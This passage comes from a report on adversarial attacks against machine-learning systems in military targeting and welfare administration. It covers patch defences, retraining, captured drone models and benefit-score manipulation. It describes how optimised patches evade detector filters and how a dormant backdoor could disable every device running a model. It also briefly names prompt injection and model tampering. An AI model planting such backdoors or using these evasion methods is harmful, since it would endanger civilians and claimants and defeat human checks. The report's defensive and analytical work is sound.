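Synthetic aperture radar builds an image from radio echoes and works at night and through vegetation. In a simulation, Zhang and colleagues put small metal reflectors on vehicles. The reflectors appear as bright spots in the radar image. The detector's mean average precision, a score out of 100 for finding and identifying objects, fell from 57 to 32. Retraining the detector on images with reflectors raised the score to 56. The bright spots would also draw an analyst's attention.

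For intercepted speech, crude methods reduced accuracy more than an optimised attack did. A model that identifies speakers was right 82% of the time on ordinary Mandarin recordings. Its accuracy fell to 70% under an adversarial attack, to 56% with added static, and to 32% when the recording's sampling rate was cut by 10%, a change people couldn't hear. An opponent who can use such simple methods has little reason to compute an adversarial example.

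RAND's conclusion that adversarial attacks pose less risk than academic research implies is persuasive for high-altitude reconnaissance. It is weaker for small attack drones, which fly well below 100 feet as they approach a target. The study left out decoys, which don't have to hide anything.

### Tyres on bombers

Satellite images from 2023 showed Russian Tu-95 bombers at Engels air base with car tyres laid across their wings. Some observers thought the tyres were meant to protect the aircraft from small drones. Others suggested that they would confuse missiles that compare a camera image with a stored picture of the target. In September 2024 Schuyler Moore, the chief technology officer of US Central Command, said that tyres on a plane's wings make the plane hard for many computer-vision models to recognise.

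The images show that the tyres were there, and Moore's remark supports the idea that they could confuse a model. Neither shows why Russia put them there or that any weapon missed because of them. Videos showed tyres on some of the bombers that Ukrainian drones hit in June 2025, but human pilots reportedly guided the drones, so the attack didn't test image matching.

The idea is plausible because covering an object can confuse a detector even without an optimised pattern, as the decal experiment showed. A developer could counter it fairly easily by adding pictures of tyre-covered aircraft to the training data, much as RAND's researchers did with the radar reflectors.

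### Filters that remove patches

Many defences look for a patch in the image and cover or smooth it before the detector runs. *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (Zheng, Sun and colleagues, 2025) compared 11 defences under the same conditions, using 13 attacks and 11 detectors. The main test measured how well the detectors found people carrying patches. Its score, average precision, runs from 0 to 100 and falls when the detector misses people or reports people who aren't there.

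The table shows six of the defences. The third column gives the worst result for any combination of attack and detector, and the last column describes what happened when the attacker designed the patch to defeat the defence.

| Defence | Mean score | Worst score | Adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| NutNet | 76.53 | 55.79 | More vulnerable than DIFFender |
| PAD | 76.12 | 40.99 | Largely unaffected |
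| NAPGuard | 75.94 | 46.93 | Weakened |
| LGS | 71.58 | 29.55 | Bypassed with smoother patches |
| SAC | 60.88 | 20.62 | Easily bypassed |
| DIFFender | 56.23 | 11.98 | Relatively robust |

The best filters more than doubled the mean score, which was 30.74 without any defence. PAD and DIFFender may not keep their lead under adaptive attack. Zheng and colleagues attribute the resilience of both to the difficulty of optimising a patch against a complex or random filter, but other image purifiers seemed robust for similar reasons until researchers found better ways to attack them.

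PAD also takes about 30 seconds per image, in which time a drone's camera could record 900 frames. In tests with printed patches, it tended to misclassify people as patches and remove them from the picture. A weapon that relied on this filter could fail to detect a civilian near its target.

Patches that look like ordinary pictures were the hardest to remove, and several filters barely improved the detectors' scores against them. However, these patches were weaker attacks. In one comparison, detectors with no defence scored above 70 against the two natural-looking types and between 34 and 44 against three more conspicuous types.

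Filters learn mainly from the patches in their training data. After Zheng and colleagues retrained the filter SAC on a larger and more varied collection, its score against one type of patch not in that collection rose from 4.17 to 71.29. Another filter, Adyolo, improved only from 18.29 to 22.36 on the same patches. An army therefore can't assume that a broader training set will protect it from an opponent's next patch design.

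Certified defences come with a guarantee that holds only if the attacker stays within limits on the number and size of patches. In a test with one patch on one common detector, the certified defence ObjectSeeker scored about 69 and NutNet about 87. The computation ObjectSeeker needs also rises steeply with the number of patches.

### Retraining on new patches

Retraining the detector requires many different patches, and each one takes a long time to compute. The usual method optimises a single patch on all the available images. *IPG* (Lee, Na and colleagues, 2025) presents an incremental method that optimises a patch on a small random sample of images, saves it, and continues from it with a new sample. This method produced 25 patches in 112.55 hours, while the usual method took 49.40 hours for one, so it was about 11 times as fast per patch. Its patches were slightly weaker, with a mean success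 rate of 60.0% compared with 66.9%.

The researchers then trained a detector on equal numbers of patched and ordinary images:

| Test | Before retraining | After retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Success of patches used in the training | 62.1% | 16.2% |
| Success of patches newly made against the retrained detector | – | 58.8% |
| Average precision on ordinary images | 65.8 | 65.5 |

Retraining worked well against known patches and barely reduced ordinary accuracy, but an attacker who made new patches against the retrained detector regained nearly all of the original success. Even the 16.2% figure is probably too favourable. On a stricter version of the precision score, the retrained detector scored 75.5 on patched images and only 46.8 on ordinary ones. A detector shouldn't do better under attack, so the test may have reused training images.

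The success rates also include objects that the detector would have missed anyway. Patches of random noise had a 52.5% success rate against the original detector, so the optimised patches added only about 10 percentage points.

RAND states that updating a model to protect against a specific attack is often trivial. Given these results, that seems right only for patterns the defender has already seen.

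Armies may also have few labelled pictures of a new enemy vehicle. Wang, Lau and colleagues (2026), in *ARMOR*, retrained detectors for aerial images with fewer than 1,000 examples. They first fine-tuned the detector normally, then trained it on pictures with random patches on the vehicles and everything else blacked out, and finally mixed in the original pictures so that it wouldn't learn to treat anything not blacked out as a vehicle. Confidence on ordinary images stayed above 0.90 on a scale from 0 to 1, and confidence under attack was up to 0.32 higher than with earlier defences. The gains held with printed patches. Most of the tests used a fixed camera above a street, so the method would need separate testing on a moving drone.

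### GARD and SABER

DARPA funded much of the early work on testing such defences through its Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception (GARD) programme. DARPA's *GARD* page lists the programme's main public products: a virtual testbed called Armory, a software toolbox for attacking and defending models, training materials for people who design defences, and APRICOT, a collection of 1,011 photographs of 60 types of physical patch. The collection by Zheng and colleagues is larger, with 94,000 images of 94 types.

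According to DefenseScoop's *DARPA transitions new technology to shield military AI systems from trickery* (2024), DARPA gave some of the tools to the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office as the programme ended. A DARPA official described the defences as state of the art, but the public record doesn't show how they perform on deployed weapons. *Imperceptible Adversarial Examples in the Physical World* (2024) notes that the programme's seventh evaluation inserted patches digitally into scenes from a driving simulator. In RAND's tests, digital patches had also worked on all the detectors, but the printed patches later failed at height.

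SABER, a newer DARPA programme, is meant to test complete systems in the field. It is building a red team, a group that acts as the enemy, to attack autonomous ground vehicles and aircraft that could enter service within one to three years. SIGNAL Media's *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming* describes a plan for four months of preparation, nine months of exercises with ground vehicles, a similar period with drones, and a final stage to write up the lessons.

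SABER doesn't appear to have published any test results yet. In May 2026 the software company Kitware (2026) announced a two-year, $4 million contract to develop physical attacks for the programme and take part in field tests. Detailed findings may therefore not appear for some time. According to DARPA, SABER's programme manager, Nathaniel Bastian, has said that there is no well-developed way to check AI systems already on the battlefield for weaknesses.

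Bastian also told SIGNAL Media that testers have focused too much on the model. An enemy can attack the sensors, data links and surroundings as well. *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (2025) argues that someone with access to the network will often find an ordinary cyber attack more practical than an adversarial example. The National Academies' *AI Technical Risks Under Operational Conditions* (2023), a chapter on testing US Air Force systems, calls strong cyber defence the first line of defence against many, and probably most, adversarial attacks.

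### When the enemy captures a drone

A drone that has to work without a radio link carries its model on board. If the drone crashes behind enemy lines, the opponent may be able to copy the model's weights and test adversarial patterns against them in private. Encryption and tamper-resistant chips can delay this, but the drone has to decrypt the weights to use them.

Zhang and colleagues measured how much knowledge of a model helps an attacker, using a simple classifier of small photographs that was 73% accurate. An attacker with the exact weights reduced its accuracy to 8%, while one who knew neither the training data nor the design reduced it to 18%. Keeping the model secret therefore preserved about 10 percentage points of accuracy in this experiment, but even the less informed attack would have made the classifier useless.

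The researchers also tested a way to recover from the theft of a model. The defender divides the training data into several parts, trains a separate model on each, and keeps all but one in reserve. If the enemy steals the model in use, the defender replaces it with a reserve model. However, each model learns from less data. Under attack by someone without inside knowledge, models trained on a third of the data were 10% to 12% accurate, compared with 18% for one trained on all of it. The researchers recommend this method only when theft is likely, as with drones that regularly fail to return.

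A unit that loses a drone should report which version of the model the drone carried. The developer can then assume that the opponent fully knows that version and prioritise replacing it wherever it is still in use.

### Getting an update to the front

RAND's researchers expect that developing a countermeasure would take days to weeks, installing a software update would take hours, and training personnel would take weeks. They do not estimate how long it would take to detect the attack, because that depends on luck, spot checks and statistical alarms. They compare the problem to the contest over radar in the Second World War, in which each side kept finding ways to defeat the other's equipment and the faster side gained the advantage.

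The effect of speed is easy to calculate. Suppose the defender needs r weeks to notice a new pattern and update every device, and the opponent then needs a weeks to design and deploy another. The share of time during which the defender is vulnerable is

r / (r + a)

If r is 5 and a is 3, the defender is vulnerable 62.5% of the time. Reducing r to 1 lowers this to 25%, even if the models are no more robust.

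Several things make r longer in the armed forces than in a company. A drone in a forward position may have no safe connection for downloading an update, so someone has to carry the files to it and check their signature there. If the images that show the attack are classified, the developer needs cleared staff and secure computers before it can retrain the model. Removing the secret parts of an image isn't always possible, because they may include the attack pattern itself.

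Until an update reaches every drone, different versions of the neural network remain in use. If one drone reports a truck and another reports nothing, their operators can't tell whether an enemy has fooled one of them or the drones have different software. An enemy with a new pattern for fooling the network can also keep using it against drones that haven't been updated. Commanders therefore need to know which version each unit has, and may want to start by updating the units that face the new pattern.

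Approval takes time too. In the US, an official normally has to accept the security risks of a military system before it can operate, and a major change can require a new assessment. The Pentagon also allows continuous authorisation, in which a team with approved methods and monitoring can release updates without repeating the full approval process each time. Like the FDA's advance approval of changes to medical devices, this may not cover an unforeseen fix.

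### Rules on military AI

US law has begun to deal directly with attacks on models. The National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal year 2024 required the Pentagon to set up a programme that pays outsiders for finding flaws in the large AI models it was adopting. Section 1512 of the act for fiscal year 2026, which became law in December 2025, gave the Pentagon 180 days to develop an AI security policy. The policy must cover threats such as model tampering, prompt injection and model extraction. Section 1513 calls for a security framework for contractors, including protection against data poisoning and theft.

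These provisions name the threats but don't specify how robust a model has to be. The 2023 version of the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, on autonomous weapons, is more specific about updates. It requires regression tests after software changes to confirm that critical safety features still work. It also requires that people be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force.

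In Britain, the Ministry of Defence's Joint Service Publication 936, published in November 2024, directs how to make military AI dependable throughout its life. The EU's AI Act, including its robustness requirements, doesn't apply to systems used exclusively for military purposes. Allied forces may therefore operate the same product under different rules and approve an urgent update at different times.

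### Several sensors and a human check

A printed pattern that fools a camera shouldn't affect a radar or a radio receiver. Suppose each of the three detects a target 90% of the time, independently of the others, and the system reports a target when at least two detect it. The system then misses 2.8% of targets. If an attacker blinds the camera, the radar and receiver must both detect the target, and the system misses 19%.

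Reporting a target when any one of the three sensors detects it would lower the share of missed targets to 1%. But if each sensor also raises a false alarm on 1% of harmless objects, this rule would flag about 3% of them, compared with 0.03% when two sensors have to agree. A commander might reasonably use the looser rule to choose areas to search, but require two sensors to agree before firing.

Sensors can also fail together. Zhang and colleagues discuss the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. The car had cameras, radar and laser sensors, but its software reclassified the pedestrian at least six times in the 5.6 seconds before impact. Each change erased the record of where she had been, so the car couldn't predict that she would cross its path. The researchers recommend that military systems keep tracking an object even when they reclassify it.

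Human confirmation mainly protects against false targets. In RAND's scenario, people review only the model's detections, so they never see a vehicle it has missed. To find missed vehicles, someone has to check a sample of the images in which the model detected nothing.

A good decoy can deceive both the sensors and the analyst. An inflatable tank with a heater, a metal reflector and a radio transmitter looks real to a camera, a radar, a receiver and a person. According to the RAND study, some radio emitters can also insert false objects into a radar image that would fool people as well as models. A more robust network makes little difference in these cases, and the analyst needs other evidence, such as whether the vehicle leaves tracks or ever moves.

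### The most dangerous failures

Killing civilians or friendly troops is the worst of these failures, because it is irreversible and an opponent may provoke it deliberately. It can also happen without an attacker. In 2003, US Patriot missile batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy jet after misidentifying them as missiles, even though human crews were supervising. A security update that improves detection of disguised vehicles could make such deaths more likely if it also makes the model falsely detect weapons in ordinary trucks. Developers should therefore test separately for new false targets and hold back any update that adds them, even if it stops a known attack.

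The next threat is a backdoor that stays dormant until war breaks out. The chance of one is probably low, but it could disable or redirect every device running the same model on the first day of the war, when there is no time to retrain. Peacetime exercises and searches for hidden triggers cannot reliably find it. A second model from a different supplier, built on a different base model, is expensive but limits how much of a force a single backdoor can affect.

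Missed threats can also cost many lives. In most systems they are less serious than a backdoor, because an adversarial pattern usually hides one vehicle for a limited time and other sensors may still find it. This does not hold for a system that defends a base against missiles or drones, where a single miss can be as deadly as a strike on the wrong target and may leave no time to check again.

Decoys do damage gradually. If an opponent hides 10 real launchers among 30 convincing fakes, an army that fires 20 missiles at different targets will hit only 5 real launchers on average. Decoys also take up analysts' time, and analysts who have examined many fakes may dismiss a real launcher. However, the army can use each decoy it identifies as a training example, and commanders can hold their fire while they look for more evidence.

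Loss of trust is the most recoverable failure as long as staff can still do the work without the system, because commanders can switch it off. It is more serious when a force has cut the people who used to examine images by hand, since an opponent might then gain as much from one well-publicised deception as from an adversarial pattern that works every time. Commanders are less likely to abandon the whole system if they know which version failed, under what conditions, and which units already have the fix.

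## Social-service systems

A welfare agency, unlike an army, can't treat everyone who tries to fool its model as an enemy. The people who change what they report include those the agency exists to help, and many of them have done nothing wrong. A defence that works well against an enemy could leave these people without money for rent.

### Which systems use neural networks

Most of the best-known models in social services are simpler than the networks in earlier sections:

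| Task | Example | Type of model |
|---|---|---|
| Identity checks | Comparing a selfie with the photo on a driving licence | Neural networks |
| Fraud scoring | Rotterdam's ranking of welfare recipients for investigation | Many small decision trees added together |
| Benefit eligibility | Colombia's poverty score for subsidised health insurance | Weighted sum of answers |
| Child-welfare screening | Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, scoring calls about possible abuse or neglect | Regression |

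The results on small pixel changes therefore apply directly only to identity checks, and the results on prompt injection apply directly only to the language models that some agencies use to read or summarise documents. The results on poisoned training data, negative flips and staged releases apply to any model that learns from data.

The field evidence below comes from systems that use weighted scores or other simple rules. It is still relevant to neural networks, because people's responses depend on what they know about a rule and how much effort or money it takes to respond, whatever model computes the score.

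### Fraud, manipulation and honest changes

Suppose a model receives the same numbers for three housing-benefit applicants, whose declared monthly income fell from €1,600 to €1,100 just before they applied. The first still earns €1,600 and has hidden part of it, which is fraud. The second has cut their working hours to get below the income limit, which may be legal. This is strategic manipulation, which means changing one's reported or real circumstances to obtain a better decision. The third has lost a shift or is correcting a mistake on an earlier form.

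Cofone and Strandburg (2026), in *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem*, use the narrower term "gaming" for socially undesirable behaviour that wins someone an unwarranted decision. Under their definition, using knowledge of a rule to become properly eligible or to avoid an unjustified refusal is not gaming.

People adjust their answers when they think money depends on them. Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2020), in *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning*, cite an experiment in Indonesia that added a question about flat-screen televisions to a census. On a follow-up survey, people under-reported owning one by 16%. But if a developer labels every suspicious change as an attack and retrains the model on those labels, the model will learn to flag honest reports of changed circumstances, such as a lost shift at work.

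### A game between an agency and its claimants

Milli, Miller and colleagues (2018), in *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification*, describe this conflict as a game with two moves. The agency publishes a rule f, or someone leaks it. Each person with features x can then change them to x′, and chooses the x′ that maximises

f(x′) − c(x, x′)

Here f(x′) is 1 if the rule approves the case and 0 if it doesn't, and c is the cost of the change as a fraction of what approval is worth. People make the change only if it costs no more than approval is worth.

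Suppose a disability benefit is worth €1,000, and the agency awards it to anyone whose documents earn enough points. Earning extra points involves costs such as doctors' fees, travel and unpaid leave. An adviser can reduce these costs, but some eligible people don't have one.

| Group | People | Points without extra effort | Cost of each extra point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eligible, with an adviser | 70 | 52 | €50 |
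| Eligible, without an adviser | 30 | 52 | €250 |
| Ineligible, close to qualifying | 40 | 42 | €50 |
| Ineligible, far from qualifying | 60 | 35 | €50 |

With a threshold of 50, all the eligible people qualify without effort, but all the ineligible people can afford to reach it too. Raising the threshold changes the results as follows:

| Threshold | Ineligible people approved | Eligible people refused | Correct decisions | Average cost of qualifying for eligible people |
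|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 100 | 0 | 50% | €0 |
| 60 | 40 | 30 | 65% | €880 |
| 63 | 0 | 30 | 85% | €1,210 |

At 60, people who are far from qualifying would have to pay €1,250 and eligible people without an adviser would have to pay €2,000, so both groups give up. At 63, the agency makes the fewest mistakes, and every remaining mistake involves an eligible person who couldn't afford to respond.

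The last column is what Milli and colleagues call the social burden. They prove that this burden always rises when an agency becomes more accurate by moving away from the threshold that would be best without manipulation. The proof assumes that it costs more to look better qualified and that everyone responds perfectly, though they consider perfect responses unlikely in practice. *The Disparate Effects of Strategic Manipulation* (2018) traces unequal errors between groups to their unequal costs of responding.

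Instead of raising the threshold, the agency could confirm certificates with the doctors who signed them, which would make misleading points more expensive without affecting honest ones. If a misleading point cost €150, even the ineligible people who are close to qualifying would have to pay €1,200 to reach the original threshold of 50. No ineligible person would try, and all 200 decisions would be correct. The agency would pay for the checks, and eligible people would pay nothing.

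### How officials changed scores in Colombia

In the 1990s, Colombia began giving each family a poverty score from 0 (poorest) to 100, based on a household interview and a fixed formula. Urban families with a score of 47 or less could get subsidised health insurance. In *Manipulation of Social Program Eligibility*, Camacho and Conover (2010) examined the records of about 18 million people interviewed between 1994 and 2003.

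The central government gave local officials the formula sometime after July 1997. From 1998, far fewer families scored just above 47 than just below it, and the gap grew over the following years. Household surveys that had no effect on benefits showed no such gap. The researchers also checked whether the formula, a recession or the order of the interviews could explain it, and concluded that none of them did.

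Much of the manipulation seems to have come from local officials rather than claimants. One municipality recorded interviews with about 45,000 people from different neighbourhoods on a single day, all with a score of 31. The researchers found about 415,000 people with suspiciously similar answers. Of these, 97% were below the threshold of 47, compared with about half of people in a national survey. The drop at 47 was also larger where mayoral elections were closer, which suggests that some politicians exchanged eligibility for votes.

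Camacho and Conover roughly estimate that three million people had altered scores and that this cost 7% of the health and social security budget. Some of these people may have been in need, so the 7% figure doesn't measure how much money went to the wrong families.

A stricter threshold would not have stopped officials who could enter whatever answers they needed. More useful defences are records of who entered each answer, limits on how many interviews one official can submit in a day, and independent checks of a random sample.

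An agency can also watch for claims that cluster on the favourable side of a threshold. Suppose 3,000 claims normally fall within three points of the threshold on each side. By chance, the two counts would typically differ by about √6,000, or 77, so a difference of 400 would be strong evidence that something had changed. It wouldn't show which claims were false or who had altered them.

Colombia introduced a new questionnaire in 2003 and kept the new formula secret, but a 2008 study cited by Camacho and Conover still documented manipulation by individuals.

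### Anticipating manipulation in Kenya

An agency can also expect people to change their behaviour in response to a rule and allow for this when training the model. *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2025) tested this approach in Kenya with a smartphone app and 1,557 participants. The app recorded how people used their phones, and in some weeks it paid them up to 1,000 shillings (about $10) if it classified them as, for example, high earners.

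The researchers first measured how hard it was to change each behaviour by paying randomly chosen people to do so. In their model, a change of size s costs the person ½·c·s², where c is larger for behaviours that are harder to change. If a rule pays β for each unit, the person gains most by making a change of

s = β / c

Texting was easy to change, with a difficulty parameter c of about 0.035 cents. A standard rule for recognising high earners deducted 0.395 cents for each text sent, so the model predicts that an average person would send about 11 fewer texts a week. The manipulation-robust rule deducted only 0.107 cents per text, which reduces the predicted drop to about 3 texts a week. It kept most of its weight on outgoing calls, which were harder to change.

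Manipulation does damage because some people can change their behaviour more easily than others. Those at the 90th percentile of ability to game the rule found it about twice as easy as those at the 10th, so a rule that is easy to manipulate partly rewards skill at manipulation. If everyone changed by the same amount, the agency could adjust the threshold to compensate.

The table shows the typical error in the weekly payment, averaged over several target characteristics.

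| Rule | Participants not told the rule | Participants told the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | $3.78 | $4.64 |
| Manipulation-robust | $3.71 | $4.13 |

Revealing the standard rule raised its error by 23%. The robust rule, when revealed, had an error 9.3% higher than the secret standard rule's. An agency that used the robust approach could therefore publish its rule with a much smaller loss of accuracy.

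However, the rules were simple sums of at most three behaviours, and phone use explained only about 3% of the variation in income. The experiment doesn't show that the approach works for neural networks, or for people whose rent depends on the decision. Estimating the costs also required weeks of randomised payments, which few welfare offices could offer.

The usual alternative is to retrain the model after people have manipulated it, which can go badly. In a simulation for the 2020 version of their paper, Björkegren and colleagues chose settings to make standard methods fail. A standard rule's average squared error was 0.27 before anyone responded to the rule and 3,961 afterwards.

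Retraining once reduced the error to 626, and retraining twice reduced it to 8.4. After a thousand rounds it was 1.96, about the same as the 1.94 that the robust rule achieved immediately. When each retraining used only the latest round of data, the retrained rule switched back and forth and never settled.

The robust rule did worse when its cost estimates were wrong. Its error was 10.8 when the estimates were double the true costs and omitted links between behaviours. Two rounds of ordinary retraining then reduced the error to 2.5, so an agency with only rough estimates could still use the robust rule as a starting point.

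Some policymakers remove features that are easy to manipulate. *Strategic Feature Selection* notes that it isn't well understood when this makes predictions more accurate. A feature that some people manipulate can still contain useful information about everyone else, and the Kenyan rule kept a reduced weight on outgoing texts for that reason.

### Records that have to stay plausible

A benefit application may have only 20 fields, and an applicant may control five of them. In the linear model from the first section, changing 10,000 inputs by 0.01 each shifted the score by 5, but changing five inputs by the same amount would shift it by only 0.0025.

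An attacker has to make a few large changes, and the altered record still has to make sense. A two-year-old can't have a salary, a monthly loan payment has to match the loan's amount, interest rate and length, and a postcode can't change by 1%. Attacks designed for images often ignore such constraints and produce impossible records, which an ordinary consistency check would catch.

In 2024, Thibault Simonetto, Salah Ghamizi and Maxime Cordy developed an attack that respects these constraints. They tested it on five types of neural network for tabular data, using four datasets, one of which contained loan applications. It outperformed every earlier attack in 17 of the 20 combinations of network and dataset. Developers who tested a network only with the older attacks would therefore have overestimated its robustness in most cases. None of the datasets came from a welfare agency, and the attack's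 success doesn't show how easily an applicant could obtain supporting documents.

The best protection is often to take important fields from a source the applicant can't change. If income comes directly from the tax office, a dishonest applicant has to deceive the tax office as well. But tax records may be months out of date or contain another person's earnings, which makes some honest claims harder. Applicants therefore need a way to correct the records.

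### Stolen identities and synthetic faces

In social services, evasion attacks on neural networks are best documented in identity checks. The 80,000 attempts to fool ID.me's checks included masks and photographs as well as deepfakes. FinCEN, the US Treasury's financial-crime agency, warned in November 2024 that banks were reporting more suspected deepfakes, often fake identity documents, but it gave no total.

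The best official figures cover stolen identities in general. The US Labor Department's inspector general identified $45.6 billion in potentially fraudulent unemployment payments between March 2020 and April 2022, including payments on claims that used the Social Security numbers of dead people or federal prisoners. A better face-recognition model would have helped only in states that compared claimants' faces.

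Stricter identity checks also shut out honest people. In a study published in 2024, researchers working with the US General Services Administration had 3,991 people test five commercial products that compare a selfie with the photo on an identity document. One product performed equally across demographic groups but still rejected about 10.5% of genuine users. Another rejected Black participants and people with darker skin more often than other participants.

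At a rejection rate of 10.5%, an agency with 100,000 genuine applicants would have to verify 10,500 of them in another way. Some may lack a working camera or be unable to travel to an office. If the only alternative is a long wait, the defence against fake faces leaves people in need without money.

Organised groups often leave traces that a face check doesn't use, such as many claims that share a bank account, device or address. Comparing claims can reveal these groups even when each claim looks convincing on its own. But people living in a hostel also share an address, and a charity may submit applications for hundreds of clients from one computer. An agency should therefore investigate such links before it stops payments.

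### Honest people under suspicion

The Dutch childcare-benefits scandal is a well-documented case of what can happen when an agency tightens its controls. In 2013, after news reports that gangs had used Bulgarian citizens to claim Dutch benefits, politicians demanded tougher action against fraud. The tax authority began using a risk model to select applications for closer checks. According to Amnesty International's 2021 report *Xenophobic Machines*, the model treated non-Dutch nationality as a risk factor, and the officials who checked the selected files received no explanation of its scores.

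The authority wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of fraud. It made many repay the whole benefit because of small mistakes such as a missing signature, which left some families with debts of tens of thousands of euros. The government resigned over the scandal in January 2021.

Amsterdam tried to avoid these mistakes with a model called Smart Check, which selected welfare applications for investigation. It used 15 pieces of information, and people could inspect how it produced its results. MIT Technology Review, Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper Trouw reported in 2025 that the first version wrongly flagged migrants more often than Dutch citizens. The developers adjusted the training data to correct this. In a trial with real applications, the new version wrongly flagged Dutch citizens and women more often instead, and the city abandoned the project.

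Neither case was an adversarial attack, since the Dutch parents hadn't manipulated the model and nobody had tampered with Amsterdam's data. The Dutch case shows that real organised fraud can lead an agency to adopt defences that mainly hurt other people. In Amsterdam, an update that corrected one group's errors created new ones for other groups, much like the negative flips described earlier. Before releasing a stricter model, an agency should therefore measure how many honest people in each group the model would newly flag or refuse.

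The harm from a false alarm also depends on what action follows the score. A phone call asking for a missing document takes a few minutes of the claimant's time, but stopping the payment may make them lose their home.

### Why investigating only flagged people biases retraining

An agency usually learns whether a claim was fraudulent only if someone investigates it. Suppose two groups each submit 10,000 claims, and 2% of each group's claims are fraudulent. The current model sends 10% of the first group's claims to investigators but only 1% of the second group's. If it selects claims within each group no better than at random, investigators will find about 20 frauds in the first group and 2 in the second.

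A developer who treats all other claims as honest will conclude that fraud is ten times as common in the first group. After retraining on these labels, the model will send even more of that group's claims to investigators. The developer will also have labelled undetected fraud as honest, which in effect poisons the training data.

The agency can correct for this if it knows how likely each claim was to be investigated. Dividing the number of frauds found by that probability gives 20 / 0.10 = 200 in the first group and 2 / 0.01 = 200 in the second, which are the true totals. This works only if every claim has some chance of being investigated, so investigators have to spend part of their time on randomly chosen cases. Estimates based on two discovered frauds are also very uncertain, and the agency would need a much larger sample to rely on them.

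Allegheny County's child-welfare tool estimates how likely a child is to be removed from home within two years. If staff decide not to investigate a call, they may never learn whether the child was in danger. Families who use public services also leave more records in the data than families who pay for private help. A malicious caller could add to these records by making false reports about a former partner. Staff should therefore record whether an investigation confirmed each report before developers use it for retraining.

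### Secrecy, explanation and appeal

Agencies often keep fraud models secret so that people can't work around them. But claimants need to know why the agency refused them to correct a wrong entry or appeal. EU data protection law gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic" of certain automated decisions. In a February 2025 case about credit scoring, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that this includes an explanation of how the system used the person's data. A company that wants to withhold something as a trade secret must show it to a court or data protection authority, which then decides what the person may see.

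Secrecy protects best against people who make a single claim. An organised group can submit several claims and learn from the results. If the score runs from 0 to 100, seven trial claims are enough to find a hidden threshold, because each can halve the remaining range. Insiders, like the officials in Colombia, may already know the rule.

Hiding a rule can harm the agency. *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?* (2025) analyses what happens when people can't see the current rule and respond to an average of earlier ones. In some cases, the guaranteed limit on the agency's mistakes is 1/(1 − γ) times as high as with a public rule, where γ is between 0 and 1 and sets the weight of past versions. With γ = 0.9, the limit is ten times as high. *Ambiguous Strategic Classification* (2026) finds that complete secrecy isn't always best for the agency, and suggests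 that regulators limit how vague a system may be instead of requiring full disclosure.

When participants in the Kenyan experiment knew the rule, about 75% of the estimated changes in their behaviour were in the direction it rewarded, compared with 39% when they had to guess. An honest claimant who guesses wrongly may leave out evidence that would have helped. People who can pay an adviser are likely to know more about a rule than those who can't. *The Disparate Effects of Partial Information in Bayesian Strategic Learning* (2025) adds that fairness depends on how people perceive a rule, especially when some know more about it than others.

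Cofone and Strandburg warn that agencies and companies may also exaggerate the risk of gaming to hide a biased or inaccurate model. They propose publishing error rates and how these differ between groups, because this information doesn't help anyone game the system. If the differences were large, the agency would have to disclose more unless it could show why it shouldn't.

A claimant needs to know which facts the agency used and which counted against them, but the agency can show the exact weights and thresholds to an independent auditor instead. The agency has to keep the version of the model that made the decision in case the claimant appeals.

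### What the EU AI Act requires

Under the EU's AI Act, systems that public authorities use to decide who gets essential benefits are high-risk. The Act's list of high-risk biometric systems doesn't include face recognition that only confirms a person's claimed identity, so an identity check may face lighter rules than the benefit decision that depends on it.

High-risk systems must have an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their use. Where appropriate, developers must take measures against poisoned data, poisoned models, adversarial examples and attacks on confidentiality. If a system keeps learning after release, developers must also reduce the risk that its biased outputs become its future training data, as can happen when an agency investigates only the people the system flags.

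The EU AI Act doesn't set a minimum robust accuracy. Harmonised standards are supposed to supply the technical details, but the first of these for high-risk AI, on quality management, appeared only in October 2026. The rest are still under development, according to *AI Act*, a timeline from the European Parliament's research service.

A security update can require a new assessment if it counts as a substantial modification. This is a change that the provider didn't plan for in the original assessment and that either affects compliance with the Act's requirements or alters the system's purpose. For a system that keeps learning, changes that the provider specified in advance don't count as substantial modifications. Providers therefore have a reason to describe likely security fixes before they need them, as with the FDA's change control plans.

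An amendment has postponed these rules. EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) reported the Council's final approval on 29 June 2026. The requirements for high-risk uses such as benefit decisions now apply from 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products, including many medical devices, from 2 August 2028. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the changes are mostly cosmetic and that the EU has only gained more time.

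The Act as first published could discourage security work on existing systems. It gave public authorities until August 2030 to bring older high-risk systems into compliance, but applied the rules sooner if a system's design changed significantly. An agency could therefore delay compliance by leaving a vulnerable model unchanged.

The Act's exclusion for military, defence and national security systems depends on how a product is used. If an army and a welfare agency buy the same face-recognition product, only the army's use is exempt.

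### Which failures do the most harm

As in medicine, the ranking depends on the severity of the harm, the number of people affected and how long a failure could go unnoticed.

Missing a child in danger is the most serious error because the child could die, which no appeal or payment can undo. There is little public evidence that anyone has attacked a screening model to cause this error. An update could cause it by accident, for example if developers made the model less sensitive to repeated calls because some callers were malicious. Developers should test such a change on past cases in which a child was seriously harmed, and staff should be able to investigate a case whatever its score.

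Errors that nobody can contest rank second. Appeals limit the harm of almost every other kind of mistake, and without them a system can repeat the same mistake for years. Nobody may notice, because there are no corrections from appeals to reveal the fault. The lack of appeals is also among the easiest failures to prevent, since fixing it takes records, explanations and staff rather than a better model.

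Wrongful accusation ranks third. It can leave a family with debts, a damaged reputation and a reason to avoid public services. It affects fewer people than wrongful refusal but usually does more harm to each. Agencies can limit the damage by requiring evidence from a person's own case before accusing them, and by continuing payments while they investigate.

Defences that refuse honest claimants rank fourth, although they probably affect the most people. A refused claimant may get the money later if there is a quick alternative, such as an in-person appointment. Without one, this failure should rank higher. It is also easy to overlook, because people who give up disappear from the agency's data, and the fall in claims can look like a fall in fraud.

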